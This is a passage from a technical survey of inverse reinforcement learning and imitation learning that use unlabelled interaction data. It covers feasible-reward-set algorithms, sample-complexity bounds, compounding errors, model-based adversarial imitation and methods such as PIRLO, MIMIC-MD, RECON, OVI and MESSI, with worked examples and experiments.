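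If a learner has never seen the alternatives to an expert's actions, the rewards it can be sure of cannot describe an expert who gives up something now for something later. Suppose a driver joins a slow queue for an exit. A natural explanation is that queueing is unpleasant but the exit is worth it. However, a learner who has never seen anyone stay in the fast lane cannot rule out that the fast lane also reaches the exit, which would make queueing a mistake under that reward. The learner can be sure only of rewards under which queueing gives at least as much immediate reward as the alternatives. Under any of these, an agent that maximised immediate reward and broke ties in the expert's favour would copy the expert. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL from such data comes close to behaviour cloning and inherits its limitations.

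This result concerns what a learner can conclude with certainty, so a learner willing to take a risk can still choose reward A from among the undecided rewards. The result also assumes a deterministic expert. A soft-optimal expert sometimes goes right, so the learner would eventually find out from the demonstrations where "right" leads, without a second dataset.

Unlabelled data remove the restriction for any action whose consequences they reveal. If the learner knows the next-state distribution of action a, and that distribution differs from the one for e, then at least one certain reward gives a higher immediate reward for a than for e (Proposition 8.2).

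The learner can construct such a reward by assigning rewards to the next states so that the average after e is higher than the average after a, which is possible because the probabilities differ. Since e then leads to more reward at the next state, r(s, a) can be raised above r(s, e) while e remains the better choice overall. Setting all rewards after that to zero and heavily penalising the untried actions along the expert's route prevents the unknown parts of the dynamics from changing this result. Reward A has the same form. It makes G worth 1 more than L and gives half of that difference to "right" as immediate reward.

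The proposition guarantees at least one such reward for each action. How many more there are depends on what the learner knows about what lies further along the route. If L had an untried exit, the learner would have to allow that it might lead somewhere very good, and reward A might become undecided again.

### Two algorithms for finite data

Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating the certain and not-excluded sets from a limited number of trajectories. The simpler one, IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), has three steps.

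1. From the demonstrations, list the states the expert visits at each stage and the action it takes there.
2. From the behaviour data, list the state-action pairs that occur at each stage and count where each one led. The fractions serve as estimates of the transition probabilities.
3. Compute the two sets as if these estimates were exact.

Since the sets contain infinitely many rewards, a program cannot list them, but it can test a candidate reward. It works backwards from the last stage and calculates the highest and lowest value each action could have. For an action that never occurs in the data, it calculates the highest value by assuming the action leads to the best possible next state, and the lowest by assuming it leads to the worst. The candidate is certain if the expert's action is at least as good as every alternative at its highest value, and not excluded if the expert's action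 is at least as good as every alternative at its lowest. The computing time is proportional to the number of stages, the number of actions and the square of the number of states.

Treating the estimates as exact can lead IRLO to certify an infeasible reward when the dynamics are random. Suppose "right" leads to L with probability q and to G otherwise. Under reward A, going right then returns 0.5 + (1 − q), so A is feasible only if q is at least 0.5. If the true q were 0.4 and the only recorded attempt at "right" ended in L, IRLO would estimate q as 1 and certify A, even though A is infeasible. C is easier to exclude because going right under C returns 0.5 + 0.5q, which is more than the 0.5 from going left unless q is zero. C is therefore infeasible if "right" ever leads to L.

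The second algorithm, PIRLO (Pessimistic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), adds a margin of error by considering all dynamics within a certain distance of the observed fractions, except those in which the expert's action leads to a state that the demonstrations never reach. It certifies a reward only if it passes under all of these dynamics, and excludes a reward only if it fails under all of them. With high probability, the true dynamics are among those considered, in which case the estimated certain set contains only feasible rewards and the estimated not-excluded set contains every feasible reward. Lazzati and colleagues call this property inclusion monotonicity. An algorithm could achieve it trivially by certifying and excluding nothing, so they also require the estimated sets to approach the true bounds as the data grow.

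In the random version of the example, five attempts at "right" that all ended in L would be enough to certify A with 95 per cent confidence, because this would happen less than about 3 per cent of the time if q were below one half. PIRLO would need more attempts, because its margins have to hold for every state-action pair at once.

PIRLO also simplifies the computation by choosing the least favourable dynamics separately for the expert's action and its alternative. An exact test would evaluate both under the same dynamics, which is a difficult optimisation problem. The simplification makes the certain set somewhat smaller and the not-excluded set somewhat larger than an exact test would, so any errors it introduces are conservative.

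### How many trajectories the guarantees require

For both algorithms, the sufficient number of demonstrations grows in proportion to

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ)),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and ρ is the probability that a run includes the rarest state-action pair on the expert's routes. Suppose the expert visits some state in 1 per cent of runs. The chance of missing it in n demonstrations is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. A state that appears in one run in a thousand would need about 3,000 demonstrations. If there were ten states that each appeared in 1 per cent of runs, about 530 demonstrations would be enough to see all of them with 95 per cent probability.

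The accuracy the learner wants, ε, affects only the behaviour data. For IRLO, the main term in the sufficient number of behaviour trajectories is

H³ · Z · ln(1/δ) · (ln(1/δ) + S) / ε².

H is the number of stages, Z is the number of combinations of state, action and stage that the behaviour policy covers, and S is the largest number of states it covers at any one stage. Doubling H can multiply this number by 16, because Z may double as well. Another term, which does not depend on ε, accounts for the need to see the rarest pair in the behaviour data at least once.

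The accuracy ε measures the distance between the estimated sets and the exact ones. For each reward in one set, Lazzati and colleagues find the nearest reward in the other, then take the largest of these distances. Within the covered region, they weight the difference between two rewards by how often the behaviour policy visits each pair, so errors on rarely visited pairs contribute little. They also divide by the size of the larger reward, since feasible rewards can be arbitrarily large. Equal accuracy on every pair requires more data, because H⁴ divided by the probability of the rarest covered pair replaces H³Z.

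PIRLO's caution adds a term with H⁶ in place of H³Z, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy takes the rarest pair on the expert's routes. Doubling the task length H multiplies this term by 64. Behaviour data can therefore differ too much from the demonstrations. Trajectories that leave the expert's route reveal the alternatives, but the behaviour policy must also follow the expert often enough for PIRLO to estimate where the expert's own actions lead.

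All these figures are upper bounds. Lazzati and colleagues do not prove lower bounds, so a better algorithm might need much less data, or a better analysis might show that the same algorithms need much less.

### A test on highway driving

Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO to check rewards from other IRL algorithms or from human guesses. They tried this on recordings that Likmeta and colleagues had collected from ten people driving in a simulator. The road had three lanes, each trajectory had 400 stages, and at each stage the driver could turn left, turn right or continue forward. To obtain a finite list of states, Lazzati and colleagues reduced the 25 features in the original records to four yes-or-no features, such as whether a car was directly ahead, and five levels of speed, which makes 80 states. They treated each driver in turn as the expert and pooled the trajectories of all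 ten as behaviour data.

The experiment tested three rewards. The first rewards whatever the driver did. The second, based on Likmeta and colleagues' analysis of what the drivers cared about, penalises having a car ahead, having a right lane that is not free, and changing lane. The third reverses the sign of the second, so it rewards all of these. The table gives the number of drivers for whom PIRLO returned each result.

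| Reward | Certain | Undecided | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards the driver's own actions | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalises obstructions and lane changes | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Rewards obstructions and lane changes | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PIRLO excluded the reversed reward for every driver, so the check can catch a reward that is badly wrong. It certified only the reward that restates the driver's behaviour, and a learner could have written that reward down without any behaviour data. For six drivers, its check of the plausible reward was inconclusive. One possible explanation, which Lazzati and colleagues do not test, is that ten people who mostly drive sensibly provide little evidence about the consequences of driving badly.

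The four exclusions are harder to interpret. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, and Lazzati and colleagues note that their second reward differs from the one Likmeta and colleagues described. Reducing the records to 80 states also merged situations that drivers treat differently, so in the reduced data the drivers no longer behaved like the deterministic experts the theory assumes. The reduction also caused more conflicts between the datasets, in which the pooled data showed an expert's action leading to a state that the expert's own demonstrations never reached. Lazzati and colleagues removed the conflicting records, and they report that PIRLO would otherwise not have certified even the reward that restates the driver's behaviour.

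The test also shows that the accuracy guarantee is far from practical. With 400 stages, ε can range from 0 to 800. Even with an allowed error of 80, H⁶/ε² is about 6 × 10¹¹ trajectories before multiplying by the remaining factors. The inclusion property does not require any particular accuracy, but it does assume a deterministic expert and enough demonstrations to reveal all the states the expert visits.

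### When the learned dynamics are wrong

Many practical methods produce a single reward instead of a set. They estimate the dynamics and then use that estimate to fit a reward, so errors in the dynamics can become errors in the reward. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues analyse this effect for a soft-optimal expert with a temperature of one. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, first fits a dynamics model to recorded transitions. It then searches for the reward that makes the demonstrated actions most probable, assuming that the expert is soft-optimal in the learned model.

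To see how the error enters, let P be the true dynamics, P̂ the learned model and V the soft value function in that model. Ignoring for now a penalty that the method adds for uncertainty, the log-probability of a demonstrated action is

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s),

with the average taken over the next states that P̂ predicts. When we add these terms along a demonstration, discounting each step, every state after the first contributes −V(s) when the expert arrives there, while the step before has contributed the model's prediction of that same value. If the model is right, the two cancel on average and only the value of the starting state is left over. The total is then

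L̂ = (expected discounted reward along the demonstrations) − (expected V at the start).

If the model is wrong, the cancellation is incomplete. The true log-likelihood L then differs from L̂ by γ/(1 − γ) times the model's error in predicting the next state's value, averaged over the expert's occupancy. Zeng and colleagues maximise L̂ because it separates the two sets of dynamics and is easier to optimise. They prove that the gap between L and L̂ is at most γC/(1 − γ) times the model's average error on the state-action pairs the expert visits. Here the error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted next-state probabilities, and C is a constant that depends on how large the values can be. With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so an average error of 0.01 could shift the objective by as much as 0.99C.

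The two-step environment shows how this can affect the inferred reward. Suppose a soft-optimal expert goes left 62 per cent of the time and the learner knows all of reward A except g, the number at G. With correct dynamics, both L and L̂ are highest at the true value, g = 1. Then suppose the learned model wrongly predicts that "right" leads to G one time in five.

- Maximising L gives g = 1.25. In the model, going right returns 0.5 + 0.2g, and g has to be larger than 1 to keep the gap between the two routes at 0.5. The fitted policy still goes left 62 per cent of the time, so its match to the demonstrations gives no sign of the error.
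- Maximising L̂ gives g ≈ 0.77. This objective is highest when the fitted policy reaches G in the model as often as the expert reaches it in reality. The model makes G easier to reach, so a smaller reward is enough, and the fitted policy goes left only 53 per cent of the time.

Zeng and colleagues conclude from the bound on the gap that the transition data need to cover only the state-action pairs the expert visits. They guarantee that, with enough data, the reward found by maximising L̂ will have nearly the highest possible L. This does not guarantee that the reward is close to the true one, because L uses the policy that would be soft-optimal in the learned model, and that policy depends partly on the model's predictions for pairs the expert never visits. The result is therefore compatible with that of Lazzati and colleagues, whose certain rewards depend on data about actions the expert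 avoids. The behavioural model that Zeng and colleagues use also weakens the claim that limited coverage is enough, since a soft-optimal expert with finitely many actions visits every reachable pair, and the data must then cover them all.

Zeng and colleagues limit the damage from poor coverage by subtracting a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. They train several dynamics models and base the penalty on measures of uncertainty across them. The penalty discourages the fitted policy from relying on regions where the predictions are poor. They report that the method outperformed earlier offline IRL and imitation methods on simulated control tasks, especially with few demonstrations.

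The penalty can also distort the reward, because the learner uses it to explain part of the expert's behaviour. Suppose the learner's dynamics are correct, but it has little data on "right" and penalises that action by 0.3. Both objectives would then give g = 0.7, since the penalty already accounts for some of the expert's preference for going left. But an expert who knew where "right" led would not have avoided it for that reason.

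A distorted reward can still lead to the correct decision. Going left is optimal under the true dynamics for any g above 0.5, so the estimates of 1.25, 0.77 and 0.7 would all give the correct first move. But larger errors in the dynamics can change the decision. If the learned model predicted that "right" leads to G three times in ten, maximising L̂ without a penalty would give g ≈ 0.49, and the learner would conclude that the expert usually makes the wrong choice.

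## When does unlabelled interaction help recover the policy?

A learner that only has to match the expert's expected return does not need to identify the reward. A policy affects its expected return only through its occupancy, so any policy with the expert's occupancy in the same environment earns the same expected return as the expert under every reward, including A and B. This holds even if the expert is far from optimal, so the learner needs no behavioural model, but it must observe everything the expert based its actions on.

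Searching for such a policy is called occupancy matching. Even an imperfect match limits the imitation gap if every reward lies between 0 and 1. The worst reward for the learner gives 1 to the pairs the expert visits more often than the learner does and 0 to the rest, so the gap is at most the expert's total number of extra visits to those pairs. In the two-step environment, a learner that goes left nine times in ten makes, on average, 0.1 fewer visits than the expert to (start, left) and 0.1 fewer to G. Its gap is therefore at most 0.2 under any such reward, and under reward A it is 0.05.

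With unlimited demonstrations, behaviour cloning is enough to match the expert's occupancy. A learner that copies the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert visits will visit those states as often as the expert does, without needing data on where other actions lead. Unlabelled interaction data help recover the policy mainly when there are too few demonstrations to show all of these states.

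### Compounding errors

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, work out how much reward a learner loses when it has only N demonstrations. Their task has S states, H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The expert is deterministic, but its policy may change from one step to the next. At each step, the cloning learner copies the expert's action if the demonstrations include the current state at that step, and guesses otherwise.

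Such a learner makes mistakes only in states that the demonstrations missed, where it has to guess. If the expert is in some state at a given step with probability p, all N demonstrations miss that state at that step with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The state therefore adds p(1 − p)ᴺ, on average, to the chance that the learner has to guess at that step of the expert's route. This is at most 4/(9N), because the demonstrations are likely to miss a state only if p is small. Summed over all S states, the chance of having to guess at any given step, ε, is at most 4S/(9N).

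One mistake can cost far more than one reward. A learner that leaves the expert's route at step t may never find its way back, and then it loses all H − t + 1 remaining rewards. Its expected loss is

εH + ε(1 − ε)(H − 1) + ε(1 − ε)²(H − 2) + …,

which is at most εH². This effect is known as compounding errors. Substituting the value of ε gives an average imitation gap of order SH²/N, so a task twice as long needs about four times as many demonstrations for the same gap.

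No method that learns only from demonstrations can improve on this order in general. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the expert's action always leads to a state drawn afresh from the starting distribution, and every other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. Most states have probability 1/(N + 1) under that distribution. At any given step, the demonstrations miss each of these states about 37 per cent of the time, and a learner that reaches a missing state can only guess the expert's action. Letting the learner act for N episodes and ask the expert for advice along the way would not help, because whenever it departs from the advice it ends up in the dead end, where further advice is of no use.

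### What knowledge of the dynamics adds

A learner that knew the dynamics of that environment could work out the expert's action by elimination, since all the wrong actions lead to the dead end and the demonstrations never go there. Rajaraman and colleagues turn this kind of inference into a general algorithm, MIMIC-MD, for learners that know the dynamics exactly.

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves, and copy the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half.
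2. In the second half, find the trajectories that visit a state missing from the first half. From that point on, count how often the expert reaches each state-action pair.
3. Use the dynamics to calculate how often each candidate policy would reach the same pairs after visiting a missing state, and choose the candidate whose frequencies are closest to the counts.

A learner that didn't know the dynamics could do the counting in step 2 but not the calculation in step 3, because it couldn't predict where its own choices would lead. Picking the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable would not use the dynamics. Every policy that copies the expert in the demonstrated states makes the demonstrations equally probable, whatever it does elsewhere.

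MIMIC-MD matches occupancy only on the trajectories that leave known territory, which explains its rate. These are about SH/N of the expert's trajectories. The error in estimating a frequency p from N trajectories is roughly √(p/N). Over S states whose frequencies total SH/N, these errors add up to at most S√H/N at each step, so the imitation gap over H steps is of order SH^(3/2)/N. If the learner matched the expert's whole occupancy without first copying the known actions, the frequencies would total 1 instead of SH/N. The same calculation would give H√(S/N), which shrinks more slowly as the number of demonstrations grows.

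For a task with 100 states, 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, the guaranteed gap, ignoring constants, is 10 for cloning and 1 for MIMIC-MD, out of a maximum return of 100. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method with known dynamics can guarantee a gap below order SH/N, which is 0.1 here. Their 2020 paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could lower the guaranteed gap from 1 to 0.1.

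This last bound comes from an environment where the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode and only one action in each state earns a reward. If the demonstrations missed that state, the learner cannot work out which action the expert would take, even if it knows the dynamics, because every action leads to the same state. Interaction data can reveal what the expert would do in a state missing from the demonstrations only when different actions have different consequences.

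Real learners have to estimate the dynamics, and they can use unlabelled trajectories to do so. Rajaraman and colleagues note that their analysis still works when the dynamics are approximately right, with an extra term for the error. As with the feasible reward set, the behaviour policy's skill doesn't matter, but its coverage does, because step 3 needs predictions for every route that a candidate policy might take.

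### When cloning cannot be beaten

The factor of H² in the cloning bound comes from allowing the expert's rule to change at every step, so the learner has to see each state at each step separately. Most imitation systems use one network for all steps. If the expert also follows one rule throughout, the learner needs to see a state only once, at any step. The chance that a new episode contains a state missing from the demonstrations is then of order S/N, and such an episode loses at most H in reward, so the gap is of order SH/N. In the example above this is 0.1, which is as low as any learner with known dynamics could guarantee.

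Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a more general version that also covers neural networks. The learner has a class Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and it chooses the policy under which the demonstrated actions are most probable. If the expert is deterministic and returns lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitation gap is at most

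8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / N,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. The horizon does not appear except through R and Π. With A actions, there are A^S deterministic rules that stay the same throughout an episode, so ln|Π| is S ln A. If the rule may change at every step, ln|Π| is H times as large. When R is also H, this brings back the H² of Rajaraman and colleagues.

The proof avoids compounding errors by comparing whole episodes instead of single steps. The learner and the expert go through the same states until they first choose different actions, so the probability that they disagree at least once in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. A learner that rarely disagrees with the expert on the expert's trajectories will therefore rarely disagree on its own trajectories. When disagreements do occur in an episode, they reduce that episode's return by at most R, however many there are.

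Foster and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this result for every class of policies. In their example, which has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, any learner has a gap of order H/N for at least one choice of expert and reward. This holds even if the learner knows the dynamics, can question the expert while acting, and never loses more than 1 from a single mistake that the expert then corrects. Even a large amount of unlabelled data would not meaningfully help in such a case.

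Unlabelled data could still help in particular problems, such as when the expert's rule changes over time or the learner's network cannot represent the expert's policy. In the second case, Foster and colleagues note that the remaining error can again grow with the horizon, because no number of demonstrations removes the learner's mistakes.

Experts that act randomly are harder to imitate. Suppose the expert in the two-step environment goes left 62 per cent of the time. With 100 demonstrations, the learner's estimate of this figure is typically off by about 5 percentage points, which changes its return by about 0.024 under reward A. This error shrinks as 1/√N instead of 1/N. Rajaraman and colleagues still obtain a rate close to 1/N for random experts, because they average the gap over many possible datasets, where estimates that are too low cancel those that are too high. Foster and colleagues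 show that a learner with a single dataset cannot rely on the faster rate.

Their experiments agree with the theory on the role of the horizon, at least in simple tasks. They cloned experts for controlling a walking figure and for playing the Atari game Beamrider, and scaled the rewards so that longer episodes did not have higher returns. The gap in return between expert and learner barely changed with longer episodes. In a task of closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, the gap grew with the length of the sequence, apparently because longer sequences need a more complicated expert. The learners used the same network architecture as the experts, so they could represent the expert's policy, which practitioners usually can't assume.

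### Cloning both datasets together

Unlabelled trajectories also contain actions, and a learner could simply treat them as further demonstrations. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, analyse what happens when a learner pools the two datasets and clones the result. They suppose that each trajectory comes from a deterministic expert with probability η and from the behaviour policy otherwise. With N trajectories in total, the average imitation gap is at most of order

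(1 − η) · (expert's return − behaviour policy's return) + SH² ln(N)/N.

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. If 10 per cent of the trajectories come from the expert and the behaviour policy's return is 4 lower than the expert's, the first term is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, up to constants. The learner may therefore do hardly better than the policy that produced the poor data. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is of this order in some environments.

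The two-step environment is one of them. If the expert always goes left, the behaviour policy always goes right and the expert supplies 10 per cent of the trajectories, then one in ten of the pooled trajectories goes left. The cloned policy therefore goes left with probability 0.1, and its gap under reward A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Cloning even one expert demonstration without the unlabelled data would have given a gap of zero.

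Li and colleagues identify two cases in which pooling does no harm.

- If the behaviour policy is the same as the expert's, every trajectory is in effect a demonstration. The gap is then of order SH²/N with N counting both datasets, which is better than cloning the demonstrations alone.
- If the behaviour policy never visits the states that the expert visits, its actions don't interfere with the expert's. The gap is of order SH² divided by the number of demonstrations, the same as if the learner had ignored the unlabelled data.

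The condition in the second case is strict. In Li and colleagues' model, both policies start from the same distribution of states, so the states they visit overlap at the first step. To leave the expert's route, a behaviour policy must take a different action in some state the expert also visits, and a learner that pools the data will sometimes copy that action. The second case better describes recordings that start in different states from the expert's, such as a log of parking manoeuvres added to demonstrations of motorway driving.

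Whether pooling helps depends on which actions the behaviour policy takes in the expert's states, as two experiments by Li and colleagues illustrate. Both use four simulated walking and running robots and a single expert trajectory. In one, the extra data come from the training history of a reinforcement-learning agent that soon reached the expert's level, and pooled cloning did much better than cloning the expert trajectory alone. In the other, the extra data mix expert-like trajectories with copies that have noise added to the actions. The noise puts wrong actions in the expert's states, and pooled cloning did worse than cloning the expert trajectory alone. A learner can try to give less weight to samples that don't resemble the demonstrations, as the next section discusses.

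Pooling treats an unlabelled trajectory as evidence of what the expert would do, while MIMIC-MD treats it as evidence of how the environment responds to actions. For example, a recording of an average driver drifting towards the verge is poor evidence of what an expert would do there, but it is good evidence of how the car responds to the steering wheel, which a learner can use to plan a way back into the lane.

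### Trading demonstrations for interaction

Theory that assumes known dynamics does not count the interaction needed to learn them. Recent work bounds this amount for learners that can act in the environment without seeing rewards, and so choose their own behaviour policy. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) collects earlier rates and adds a new algorithm, MB-AIL. The table gives the number of trajectories sufficient for an imitation gap of ε when returns lie between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms of minor quantities. MB-TAIL is a 2023 algorithm by Xu and colleagues.

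| Method | Expert | Demonstrations | Reward-free episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, finite table of states | deterministic | HS/ε | none |
| MB-TAIL, finite table of states | deterministic | √H · S/ε | HS²A/ε² |
| Cloning, general policy class | any | σ_E² ln\|Π\|/ε² | none |
| MB-AIL, general reward and dynamics classes | any | σ_E² ln\|R\|/ε² | σ² d ln\|P\|/ε² |

Here |R| and |P| are the numbers of candidate rewards and candidate dynamics, σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return, and σ² is a corresponding variance for the learner's interaction. The quantity d measures how many different observations a learner might need before it can predict the rest.

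MB-TAIL obtains the faster demonstration rate of MIMIC-MD without knowing the dynamics in advance, but it needs far more interaction. With 100 states, 100 steps, 4 actions and an allowed gap of 1 per cent of the maximum return, the bounds in the table are about a million demonstrations for cloning, and about 100,000 demonstrations and 40 billion episodes of interaction for MB-TAIL. These are upper bounds, and practical requirements may be much lower, but they suggest that replacing demonstrations with interaction makes sense only where episodes are very quick and easy to run, as in a fast simulator.

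MB-AIL searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case imitation gap over all the candidate rewards. After each episode, it picks a candidate reward that favours the expert's trajectories over its own, and keeps every dynamics model that fits the observed transitions almost as well as the best one. For the next episode, it chooses the policy that achieves the highest return under that reward in any of the remaining models. This optimism leads it to states where its predictions might be wrong, and the data from that episode correct them.

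The last two rows show that, with interaction, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of candidate rewards instead of the number of candidate policies. Suppose an expert navigates a map of 1,000 locations with four possible moves at each, and the learner knows that the expert is heading for one of 20 destinations. If every deterministic policy is a candidate, ln|Π| is about 1,386, while ln 20 is about 3. A learner that knows the map can work out the best route to each destination and use the demonstrations only to choose among those 20 policies. If it doesn't know the map, it can first learn it from the reward-free episodes.

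The saving depends on a short list of candidate rewards that includes the true one. If the true reward is missing, a small gap on every candidate does not guarantee a small gap on the true reward. A learner that considers every possible reward has no short list, so it loses the saving.

Li, Zhou and Zhang also prove a lower bound on how much interaction a learner needs, which they say previous work lacked for general learners. The bound contains the factor exp(−N), where N is the number of demonstrations, so it shrinks quickly as N grows. This is expected, since a learner with enough demonstrations can clone the expert without any interaction. They show that MB-AIL's use of interaction is close to the best possible when there are few demonstrations.

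### Where the learner needs the dynamics

A learned model does not have to be accurate everywhere. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, bound the imitation gap under a reward that the learner never observes by the sum of two terms. With rewards between −1 and 1, they are

2/(1 − γ) · (distance between the expert's occupancy and the learner's occupancy in the model)

and

2γ/(1 − γ)² · (average error of the model where the learner actually goes).

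Both the distance and the error are total variation distances, which range from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the second multiplier is 19,800, while the maximum return is 100. An average model error of 0.001 could therefore account for a gap of almost 20, even if the learner appears to match the expert perfectly inside the model.

The average in the second term is over the learner's own visits in the real environment, which probably differ from those of the expert and the behaviour policy. This is a problem for the many methods that avoid actions whose results are uncertain under their model. Such caution is sensible when the model is fixed, but if the same cautious policy also collects the new data, it keeps returning to places the model already predicts well. A small disturbance can then push the learner just off the expert's route, where it has almost no data about how to return.

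RECON, a method from Chen and colleagues, uses a cautious main policy to do the task and a second policy to explore. The explorer is rewarded for reaching states where several versions of the model disagree, but only if the main policy could recover from them. To check this, the method simulates the main policy for a few steps from the state the explorer would reach and tests whether its behaviour becomes expert-like again. In a 500-step episode, the explorer controls 150 steps, spread out in short bursts. After training, only the main policy acts.

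The method was tested on eight simulated tasks in walking, navigation and handling objects. Every method compared had the same demonstrations and the same amount of interaction, and rewards were used only for evaluation. The method reportedly imitated the expert better, used interaction more efficiently and was more robust to disturbances. However, it predicts which states are recoverable with the same imperfect model that exploration is supposed to improve, so it may fail to explore a state because the model wrongly predicts that recovery from it is impossible.

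The result also refines the earlier finding about pooled data. Trajectories outside the expert's states are at best harmless for pooled cloning, but those just outside may be the most valuable unlabelled data for a learner that plans with a model. Trajectories far from the expert's states add little for such a learner.

### Asking the expert during interaction

Extra data about the environment may not reveal what the expert would do in states missing from the demonstrations. One remedy is to let the learner act and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reaches. This gives more than unlabelled data, since the expert's answers are a kind of new demonstration.

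*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) finds that the main benefit of such questions may be to let a simpler learner succeed. Cloning requires a network that can represent the expert's policy. The paper's algorithm, OVI, only requires the learner to represent the expert's action values, which are the expected returns from taking each action and then following the expert. These can be much simpler than the policy. If an expert has two equally good routes and chooses between them according to an elaborate habit, a cloning learner has to reproduce the habit, while a learner that works with action values can ignore it because both routes have the same value.

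OVI relies on the fact that the imitation gap equals the expected sum, over the states the learner reaches in an episode, of the value of the expert's action minus the value of the learner's. Both are measured by the expert's action values. These values are unknown, so OVI looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert's answers under every candidate value function. It fixes the policy one step at a time, starting with the first, because the states the learner reaches at any step depend only on its earlier choices. The number of questions that suffice depends on the number of candidate value functions and not on the complexity of the expert's policy, but it grows with 1/ε⁴, much faster than the rates in the table above.

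Viano and colleagues also prove that questions to the expert are necessary in one sense. A learner that has only demonstrations, and assumes only that it can represent the expert's action values, needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class. This result doesn't cover learners that also have unlabelled interaction but cannot question the expert, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit unlabelled data could provide. Viano and colleagues do show that being able to represent the reward is not enough in general, even with questions. MB-AIL needs no questions because it also assumes that the true dynamics are among its candidates.

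In the experiments with OVI on standard control tasks, the expert used a network with layers of 64 units, and the learners used networks of various sizes. Methods that didn't ask the expert questions had 10 expert trajectories, while methods that did had 10 rounds of questions. OVI had higher returns than cloning, an interactive version of cloning, and a value-based method without questions. Its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

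### When another learner can score the task

A learner might have a way to tell whether it has done the task, instead of more help from the expert. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares the two in theory. The paper proposes a robot system that predicts the results of its actions with a learned video model and uses a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets both images and text, to judge whether the predicted outcome fulfils the task. Its theorem covers C tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards, and two learners with K training episodes each. The imitator observes expert actions but no rewards, while the planner explores the environment without ever seeing an expert and can evaluate the reward of any task.

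The planner's shortfall from the best possible return shrinks in proportion to 1/√K on every task, regardless of how many tasks there are. But for any imitator, there are environments where the average shortfall is at least of order min(H, HSC/K). The planner can use each observed transition to improve its predictions for all tasks, while the imitator can use an expert action only to learn the task the expert was doing, so it has about K/C useful demonstrations per task.

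Knowing the dynamics exactly would not close the imitator's gap. This follows from the environment that Rajaraman and colleagues used for their lower bound with known dynamics, in which the agent never leaves its starting state and one action per state earns a reward. If each task has its own set of rewarded actions, an imitator with K/C demonstrations per task has an average gap of order SH divided by K/C, which is again HSC/K. The imitator knows the dynamics, but it still has to guess in every starting state that the demonstrations for that task missed. A planner that can score the actions would choose the one with the reward.

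Zhang and colleagues state limits to the planner's advantage. The planner's shortfall depends on 1/√K and the imitator's on 1/K, so the imitator can do better when there are few tasks and many episodes. For a target shortfall of ε, the planner's guarantee is better only when the number of tasks exceeds about H⁴SA/ε. With H = 10 steps, S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and ε = 1, that is about 4 million tasks, ignoring constants. The planner must also be able to score tasks that are not in its data. If it has to estimate each task's reward separately, it needs data from every task, and its guarantee weakens as the number of tasks grows, just as the imitator's does.

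## How do algorithms choose one reward or policy?

The data leave many candidate rewards and policies, but a robot can follow only one policy, and an algorithm that learns a reward first usually needs a single reward to optimise. Every algorithm therefore adds an assumption to choose among the candidates. Offline maximum-likelihood IRL assumes a behavioural model and uses the unlabelled trajectories only to learn the dynamics. Most of the methods below also use these trajectories to decide which behaviour is good, so they need an assumption about who produced them or about which states and trajectories resemble each other.

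### Similar trajectories, similar returns

MESSI, the algorithm from Audiffren and colleagues, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. Adding up each feature over a trajectory gives a list of feature counts f, and the trajectory's return is θ · f, where θ is the list of weights. MESSI builds on maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the expert's trajectories become exponentially more probable as their return rises, and picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. MESSI subtracts a penalty and maximises

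(log-probability of the demonstrations) − λ · R(θ).

To calculate R(θ), the learner takes every pair of trajectories from both datasets and multiplies their similarity by the squared difference between their returns. It then divides the sum of these products by twice the number of trajectories. R(θ) therefore penalizes a reward that gives very different returns to similar trajectories. Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

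1. Compute the policy that the current weights imply.
2. Compute how much of each feature this policy would collect on average.
3. Raise the weights of features that the expert collects more often than the policy does, lower the others, and adjust for the penalty.
4. If any weight exceeds a fixed limit, scale all of them back.

The first two steps require the dynamics, although Audiffren and colleagues suggest that recorded transitions could be used instead. The paper's update formula appears to contain a misprint, because it adds the squared difference in return, a single number, to a list of weights. Anyone implementing MESSI should therefore derive the update from the objective.

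In the main experiment, a car drives on a busy four-lane highway. The features record collisions, leaving the road, and whether the car is in the two left or two right lanes. The learner has 20 unlabelled trajectories and one demonstration, in which the expert avoids accidents and stays on the left. The true reward penalises collisions and leaving the road but does not depend on the lane. Over 50 runs, MESSI had fewer accidents than maximum-entropy IRL when at least 15 per cent of the unlabelled trajectories came from the same distribution as the expert's. When none did, MESSI had more accidents than it would have had without the unlabelled data, and adding more of this data made things worse.

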